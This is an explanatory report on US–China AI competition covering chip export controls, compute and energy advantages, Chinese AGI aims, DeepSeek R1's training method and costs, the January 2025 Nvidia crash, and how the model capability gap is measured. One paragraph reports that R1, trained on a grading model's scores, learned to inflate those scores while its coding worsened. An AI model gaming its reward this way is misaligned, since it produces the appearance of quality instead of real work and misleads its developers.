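# US–China competition in AI: chip export controls, the capability gap and the risk of panic

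## What are the United States and China competing over in AI?

The United States and China are the only two countries with well-funded companies building AI at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and politicians, companies and researchers have argued ever since about whether the restrictions work. Most people call the competition a race, but specialists on China disagree about whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal.

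### How a frontier model is made

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a huge set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by gathering a mass of text, code and images and running an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that data well. Further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions, work through problems and use software. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and every answer uses more computing power. A company therefore needs compute, the specialised chips that fill data centres, both to train a model and to run it for as long as people use it.

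For more than a decade, models have improved as developers used more compute on them. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, goes further in its policy paper *2028* (2026), arguing that talent, data and better algorithms all matter but that each is "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". This slightly overstates the case, since a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for a given result, and Chinese labs have relied on such savings. Anthropic responds that finding the savings takes experiments, which also use compute.

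### Who has what

The American advantage is largest in chips. Nvidia designs the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The most advanced production depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC therefore make repeated passes with older machines, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

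Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a US House committee in April that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more. Chinese suppliers have taken a large share of a market that American rules had partly closed to Nvidia, their strongest competitor, but they are still small beside it worldwide.

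The US also leads in planned spending. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's count, while Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years.

China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it has built the equivalent of the entire US grid, while American data centres struggle to get connected. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls power the biggest bottleneck on the American buildout. VandeHei also reports that China dominates all but one of 20 minerals important to AI hardware and related technology, and that more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went there.

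Talent is harder to assign to a side. Chan notes that Chinese researchers have made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but people move between the two countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI.

### The companies, the agencies and three terms

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete at the frontier. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build models. The Chinese field is far more crowded, as Gul (2026) describes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook American stock markets in January 2025, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Alibaba makes Qwen, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao assistant and one of the strongest video generators.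 Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026, trained only on Chinese chips. Gul argues that a field this wide keeps producing surprises, and that one company's failure would not take China out of the competition.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, including Chinese ones. In China, the State Council, the national cabinet, sets overall policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) turns the State Council's policy into programmes for particular industries.

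*Export controls* are rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology to named countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Anthropic noted in May 2026 that US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access, which means renting chips over the internet from a data centre in another country.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, while the best American ones are available only through paid services. Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, and users can remove the safeguards.

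*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accuse Chinese labs of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Chan accepts that these campaigns are serious but doubts that they fully explain Chinese progress, because the same labs publish methods that American researchers recognise as new.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

People in Washington usually see the competition as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. They consider it urgent because such a system could do AI research and build its own successor, which would build the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If this happens quickly, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. VandeHei summarizes the American view as a belief that the first nation to reach superintelligence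 "wins everything".

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers instead want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that raises output across the economy. They are pursuing this through AI Plus, a programme the State Council set out in August 2025 to spread the use of AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. VandeHei reports a goal of integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, describes an October 2026 MIIT plan to put AI development platforms into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, President Xi (2026) told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity"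 and always under human control.

The heads of China's AI companies talk quite differently, and Chan himself collected their statements in his February 2026 essay *Does China care about AGI?* DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, said the company exists to find out what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin named Moonshot after the attempt to reach AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, describing AGI as a starting point on the way to a superintelligence that improves itself.

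Some of this is salesmanship. Zhang spoke in similar terms shortly before Z.ai went public. Chinese labs may also mean something less ambitious by AGI than American labs do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese labs define it as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. But American labs are pursuing something close to that too, so the goal is still ambitious even under the softer definition.

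Chan suggests that the Chinese government is less ambitious than its own companies because officials are unsure whether today's methods lead to AGI at all, and because they do not expect the first country to reach it to keep all the benefits. Chinese firms caught up in electric cars and consumer internet services after others had gone first, and Yao has argued that they can do the same in AI.

In March 2026, a month after the essay, China's legislature passed the *15th Five-Year Plan*, the country's economic programme to 2030, which in English translation includes the phrase "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose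 AI". Official texts have used it since 2017, and after a leadership meeting in 2023 the party newspaper explained it as the opposite of AI built for a single task.

Zilan Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the milder translation no longer works, because the next sentence of the Plan deals separately with "general-purpose large models". This is a good textual point, but it concerns only half a sentence, which gives no date, budget or target. Qian herself concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Chan's April testimony does not address the point.

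The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, had gone much further, claiming that Beijing has already built AGI into its strategy and sees no conflict between that and spreading AI through industry. Part of its case is weak. The web version, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, says that an earlier speech by Xi "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", but almost any speech praising AI would meet that standard.

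The Chinese government's actions are better evidence than its vocabulary. *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings commentary by Chan, lists three signs that would point to a state-run sprint. The first is a rush to import Nvidia chips, which has not happened. Chan writes that Beijing limited imports of the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, even after Washington relaxed its rules on that chip. The second is the state pooling computing power under its own control, but the Plan orders only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The third is a retreat from open weights, and the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private, whereas Asia Society reports that DeepSeek, now partly state-owned, intends to stay open.

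Chan is probably right about the government's priorities, but they are a poor guide to what Chinese labs will build. Qian points to MiniMax, a Shanghai company that its peers regard as purely commercial, which said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in the same city reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but an American lab would count the work of both as steps towards it. Many Chinese scientists also expect AGI to come through robots that learn from the physical world, which is a slower route but suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips.

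Anthropic describes Beijing's aims in darker terms than Chan does. It says the Communist Party is "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power" and already uses AI to censor, to repress minorities and to hack foreign governments. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain from the tighter controls it recommends, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them. The two accounts differ less on Beijing's strategy. Anthropic also takes AI Plus seriously, and it rejects the word "race" because it sees no finish line.

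Chan and Anthropic disagree about how much having the best model matters. Chan argues that the long-run winner will be whoever turns AI into broad economic gains, and that a few months' lead in capability matters little. Anthropic ranks raw capability above everything else. It cites its own Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that can find and combine unknown software flaws without human help, and argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure. How much a short lead matters depends on how often such models appear and whether AI soon speeds up AI research.

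### Three contests

The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race* opens with President Trump saying, "We are leading China by a lot." Whether that is true depends on what he was measuring.

The two countries are competing to build **the best model**. American companies lead, and most estimates put the margin in months. Of all the areas of competition, this one depends most directly on compute and is the one chip controls can most plausibly affect.

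The United States and China are competing to have their AI models adopted most widely, and which country leads depends on the measure. Chinese open-weight models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In September 2026, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to AI, were Chinese. Airbnb runs much of its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen. But downloads are free, and American companies take in far more revenue. Anthropic says large businesses still mostly choose closed frontier models.

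China's National Development and Reform Commission puts the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The government is reporting on its own programme through its own news agency, and a factory with one AI camera might count the same as a factory run by AI. Robots are easier to count, and Unitree, a Chinese maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

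**Military use** is the area of competition with the least public information, and much of that information comes from interested parties. Anthropic reports that China's military, the People's Liberation Army, is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It also claims that a government could field a new capability within weeks, but gives no example of one doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the contractors Palantir and Scale AI warned Congress and the public about China and won defence contracts.

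A lead in one contest does not fully carry over to the others. A drone swarm needs only a model that is good enough and runs on hardware the army controls, so an open-weight model several months old may do. In finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software, a country's whole advantage may come from having a model that is several months ahead.

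## What did DeepSeek's R1 show, and what was it taken to show?

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. It roughly equalled o1, OpenAI's leading model of the same kind, on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a day. Within days, commentators concluded that China had caught up, that AI no longer needed many chips, and that export controls had failed. Defenders of the controls replied that the controls were working. Much of the evidence for judging these claims is in DeepSeek's own papers.

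### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes a long chain of thought in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. OpenAI had introduced the idea with o1-preview in September 2024, but users saw only the final answer. DeepSeek showed users R1's chain of thought and published the method.

DeepSeek began with V3, a general model it had released in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). It then applied reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and an algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the release, sets out a version called group relative policy optimization:

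1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a maths problem, and writes 16 separate attempts.
2. A simple program scores each attempt. It compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and it checks that the working is in the required format.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the 16 scores are. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
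4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment so that the model does not change too much at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a starting model that already solves hard problems some of the time, which is why V3 mattered so much.

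Using the group average also saved computing power, because DeepSeek didn't have to train a second model to predict how well each attempt would score. The usual method trains one, and it is often as large as the first.

DeepSeek first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, with this method alone and no human-written examples of reasoning. In January it reported that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version that *Nature* published in September, gives 77.9%. Both versions give identical scores on another maths test and two coding tests, so DeepSeek probably remeasured the same model rather than training it further. When R1-Zero answered each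 problem many times and submitted its most common answer, it reached 86.7%.

The model began to check its work without being taught to. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3, trained it on a few thousand readable worked examples, and then used more reinforcement learning and more examples. This training barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8%, but raised the score on a test of following instructions from 47% to 83%.

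The method is weaker where no program can check the answer. To make R1 more helpful in ordinary conversation, DeepSeek used another model to score its responses. Long training on those scores taught R1 to produce responses that raised its scores, while its coding got worse. DeepSeek therefore used the scores only in the last 400 training steps.

### What the $6 million paid for

The training cost of under $6 million that made R1 famous was for V3, another DeepSeek model. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still attributes it to R1 more than a year later. DeepSeek calculated the figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying the hours its chips spent on the training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a weakened version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek first published a figure for R1 in September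 2025, using the same $2 price, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
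| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5.870 million** |

DeepSeek's figures for training V3 are consistent with each other. Its cluster of 2,048 chips would take about 54 days to supply the chip-hours for the main run, and DeepSeek reported that the run took just under two months. Outsiders can check the model's size but not how much text it was trained on, so they still have to trust DeepSeek for part of the total.

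The V3 figure covers the cost of one successful training run. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", the trials in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. The R1 figure also leaves out preparatory work on a smaller model, which used older Nvidia A100 chips. Neither figure includes salaries or the cost of serving users. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours of final training probably do not include the computing used to build that model.

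In September, news outlets reported an even lower cost, as in CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The $294,000 is real, but it covers only the last stage of training, and the base model had already cost 19 times as much.

The popular comparison in January set the $6 million cost of one DeepSeek training run against the entire budgets of American companies, which were spending billions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week of the crash. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's rival to V3, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. DeepSeek also reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. If both numbers are right, V3 was several times cheaper to train than its American rival, not hundreds of times, and DeepSeek was a well-equipped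 company.

### The crash of 27 January

When the market fell, the cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) dates the main price movements to 24–27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the app's popularity had circulated. By Monday the 27th, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) treats that day as the peak of mainstream attention. Amodei suspected that the visible chain of thought was a main reason for the excitement. If he was right, this interface choice did more to alarm investors than the technical report had.

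Nvidia's shares fell 17%, reducing its market value by $589 billion. That was the largest loss in US stock market history, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore, and more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%.

The press offered more than one explanation for the share losses. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) presented the cheap Chinese model as a threat to American dominance. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia and other tech stocks win back some of Monday’s sharp losses* (2025) pointed to doubts about whether AI needed all the money going into it. These worries are separate, because a strong new competitor hurts OpenAI but still has to buy chips. Since the losses were concentrated among suppliers of computing power, investors seem to have acted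 mainly on the second worry, although share prices over a few days cannot prove a cause.

Nvidia rose 8.8% to $128.86 on Tuesday, according to Briefing.com's closing summary, *Stock Market Update* (2025). That recovered a little over two-fifths of Monday's loss. A month later, TweakTown's *NVIDIA stocks have almost fully recovered, 1 month after DeepSeek panic sales* put the recovery at 90%, which is consistent with the $140 share price it gives.

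### Had China caught up?

R1 matched o1 on the tests that suited R1's training. DeepSeek compared it with the December 2024 version of o1, taking o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because DeepSeek had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
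| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was clearly behind on factual knowledge and somewhat behind on science and code editing. It arrived about four months after o1-preview, a short time to reproduce a new technique that OpenAI had not published. But OpenAI released a newer reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January.

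Amodei thought V3 deserved the attention that R1 was getting. He called V3 "the real innovation" and said R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done. He judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. This estimate comes from training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before. Sonnet was still ahead on many tests.

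He also argued that the gap looked smaller in reasoning because this kind of reinforcement learning was new. Every company was still spending little on it, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could therefore produce a good reasoning model until the leaders began spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 fits this account.

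Amodei leads a direct competitor of DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its internal tests or training costs. DeepSeek's published scores support only part of what he says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat V3 at repairing real software, 50.8% to 42.0%, but V3 beat it on AIME, 39.2% to 16.0%. His "7 to 10 months" is therefore a rough average across skills, with each model ahead on some. But he also went against his own interests by praising DeepSeek's engineering and by putting the cost of his company's model in the tens of millions when the public believed it was billions.

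DeepSeek may also have borrowed from OpenAI. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), media reports in January suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models to make R1. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not deliberately included such material in the final phase of training. Some indirect borrowing is therefore likely, but it cannot explain all of R1-Zero's improvement, which came from scoring the model's own attempts.

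R1's effect on other laboratories is easier to establish. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine the model for the *Nature* article, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls this rare for an AI company. One researcher told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might owe something to R1. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models, including one built on Alibaba's Qwen that scored 72.6% on AIME. For that model, distillation worked better than direct reinforcement learning. Anyone with a decent base model could now use a method previously confined to a few companies in San Francisco.

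### Did AI now need fewer chips?

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* gives the boldest version of this reading. It argues the belief that frontier AI needs massive computing infrastructure "was rendered invalid within a single news cycle", because better algorithms could replace raw compute.

Amodei replied that AI was already getting cheaper. If a $10 million model can do 40% of some set of coding tasks and a $100 million model can do 60%, an idea that doubles efficiency cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million. Companies could keep the savings, but better models are worth so much that they spend the same amount or more to train a more capable one. In his view, V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", and the only novelty was that a Chinese company had reached it first.

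Whether V3 was on trend depends on how fast costs were falling. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models by an amount worth a factor of two in cost, so he expected a model of its quality to cost about an eighth as much as theirs. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, to take an illustrative figure, V3 should have cost $3.75 million, somewhat less than the reported $5.6 million. But in 2020 Amodei's team had published an estimate of only 1.68-fold a year. At that rate V3 should have cost about $9 million, well above the reported figure. The older estimate ignores better hardware and probably understates the speed of progress by 2024, so Amodei may well be right, but his claim that V3 was on trend depends on his own guesses about the trend and V3's quality, and on a cost he would not disclose.

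V3's design also built on earlier work, which favours Amodei's view. Its largest saving came from a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token (37 billion of 671 billion in V3). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the idea through Google's work in 2020 and a flurry of papers in 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture developed from this earlier research. DeepSeek improved on a known technique and combined it with very good engineering.

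Reasoning models also give companies a new use for chips. R1-Zero became more accurate partly by writing more, up to thousands of tokens for one problem. This makes each answer more expensive to produce, so a model that was cheap to train can still be expensive to use.

Spending since then has gone the way Amodei expected, as the big American companies' plans for 2026 show. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) lists Nvidia's market value in March 2026 as $4.49 trillion, compared with roughly $3.5 trillion just before the crash. The market value is weaker evidence than the spending, since investors who were too frightened in January 2025 could be too hopeful a year later. The spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that R1 had made large numbers of chips unnecessary.

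### Had export controls failed, or worked?

The answer depends heavily on which chips DeepSeek had and when it got them. Amodei, relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis, described its reported 50,000 chips as a mixture of three Nvidia models:

- **H100:** The US had banned sales of this chip to China since its release, so any that DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled.
- **H800:** Sales were legal under the first controls, of October 2022, until the US closed the gap in October 2023. DeepSeek probably received its H800s before then.
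- **H20:** Sales were still legal in January 2025. The chip is less efficient for training and better suited to running finished models.

Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. It is uncertain how many chips DeepSeek had, or of which types, but DeepSeek reported in its papers that it used 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1.

DeepSeek trained R1 on a type of chip that the US had allowed Nvidia to sell to China, which weakens the claim that R1 proved the controls a failure. R1 exposed a mistake in the 2022 rules that Washington had corrected 15 months before the model appeared. It is much weaker evidence about the rules in force by 2025.

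A better argument against the controls is that they made Chinese engineers more efficient. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the crash, argued that the rules might be speeding up Chinese progress because engineers were finding ways to do more with limited computing power. V3 offers some support for this. Nvidia had made the H800 legal to sell mainly by slowing the links between chips, and DeepSeek put great effort into software that lets chips keep calculating while data moves between them. But other savings in V3, such as compressed memory of earlier text and less precise arithmetic, would be useful to any company that pays for computing power. American laboratories could also read the V3 report and apply the same techniques to larger clusters.

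Amodei denied that scarcity had driven DeepSeek's innovations at all. He guessed that its chip stock was within a factor of two or three of what the big American laboratories had, and wrote that it was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than they were. This supports his case against Brookings but weakens his other claim, that DeepSeek's mix of chips showed the controls were "actually working", because if DeepSeek was barely short of chips, the controls had not yet held it back much. The mix does suggest that H100s were hard to get in bulk, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only those. But DeepSeek could still train V3 on H800s, so making it settle for them was a modest success.

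He argued that the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips that he thought the most powerful systems would need in 2026 or 2027, and were never meant to keep out a few tens of thousands. He wrote that a company could hide $1 billion of purchases but hardly $100 billion, and he expected the gap in computing power to widen with the next generation of data centres. R1 was not a test of that prediction, because DeepSeek had trained it on chips from before the tighter rules took hold.

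## How far behind are Chinese models?

In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from about six weeks to about eight months. Researchers use different tests and different methods of converting test scores into months.

### Looking back and looking forward

Most researchers measure the gap by taking a Chinese model's score and finding the date on which an American model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies this method to open-weight models and counts 130 days from the release of o1-preview to that of R1.

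The measured gap depends on the date, because it is smallest on the day a model is released and grows until a better open-weight model comes out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which has about the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model.

Two models seldom have the same score, so the researcher also has to choose how to match them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated the gap for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). K3 scored about 155.5, between an American model from February and one from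 March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Trend lines through each country's best models gave a gap of 6.1 months. Trend lines reduce the effect of when individual models happened to be released, but they can also hide a sudden catch-up.

The forward gap is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. It has to be forecast, and it can be much longer than the backward gap if the leader has just made a jump. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored an estimated 161 on the ECI, well above K3. Based on the trend for Chinese models as a whole, scaling01 expected one to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Based on the separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, the forecast gap was just under nine months.

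### From many tests to one score

No single benchmark covers everything a general model can do. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined results from 16 benchmarks using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time, based on which models solved which tasks.

Each model has a capability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (delta). The chance that the model solves the task is:

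p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its capability equals the task's difficulty. A program searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best predict the actual successes and failures. CAISI gives equal weight to five areas: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI then scales the scores so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

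V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task should be about 14 times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

The ECI uses a similar method but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Both methods assume that one number can describe a model's ability. That assumption fits Chinese models only roughly, because they are often level with American ones in mathematics but well behind in hacking.

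### What a lead on Arena means

Arena, a website once called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then computes ratings that predict the votes, with much the same formula that CAISI uses but with a rival model in place of a task:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating) / 400))

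Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, an annual collection of data on the field, lists the best American model at 1,503 points and the best Chinese one at 1,464. Under the formula, a 39-point gap means that about 56 of 100 users comparing the two would prefer the American model, if nobody called a tie.

The reported American lead of "2.7%" is a 39-point gap divided by a rating of 1,464. This percentage means very little because Arena's scale, like Celsius, has no true zero, and 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Only differences between ratings predict votes, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction, but the lead would shrink to 1.6%.

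A 56% share shows a real but modest preference. It also reflects ordinary requests, which both models may handle well enough. Few voters could judge whether a model had found a genuine flaw in a web browser.

Other percentages in the news need similar care. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Small percentages mislead near the top of a test marked from 0 to 100, even though such a test has a true zero. If the leader solves 95% of the tasks, a model that is 6% worse solves about 89% and fails on more than twice as many.

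### Seven months or four?

Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In a separate analysis, it found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

The seven-month average covers three years, while the four-month average covers only a few months of 2026. They also compare different groups, since the four-month figure is for open-weight models, which need not be Chinese. In July 2024, when Chinese models were much further behind, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind on Raschka's count. By 2026 the leading open-weight models in Epoch's data came from China, so the four-month figure fairly describes Chinese models in that period, and the seven-month figure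 mostly reflects earlier years.

An estimate of four months may be slightly low. In Epoch's scores, Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) came almost six months after GPT-5, the first American model to score higher, and Kimi K2.6 (April) came five months after Gemini 3 Pro.

The scores are uncertain too. K2.6 had 151.6 points, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. American models had passed the bottom of that range eight months earlier, while the top is above the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. The real uncertainty about the gap is probably smaller than this, because American models have similarly lopsided intervals and much of the error is likely to affect both sides. Still, a one-month difference between two ECI estimates is too small to mean much.

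### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with benchmark scores that placed it close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models about two months old. CAISI ran its own tests and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's results include these:

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
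| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 in maths and science, but every model in the table scores 90% or more on those tests, so they are no longer useful for comparing the models. It fell well short on the last three tests, for which DeepSeek had reported no results. PortBench is private, and only a few outsiders have had access to the ARC tasks. The eight-month figure therefore comes mostly from three difficult tests, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on one of them, the hacking puzzles, from a sample.

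CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its tests are harder on Chinese models than the ones DeepSeek chose, but DeepSeek had a strong incentive to choose tests that suited it.

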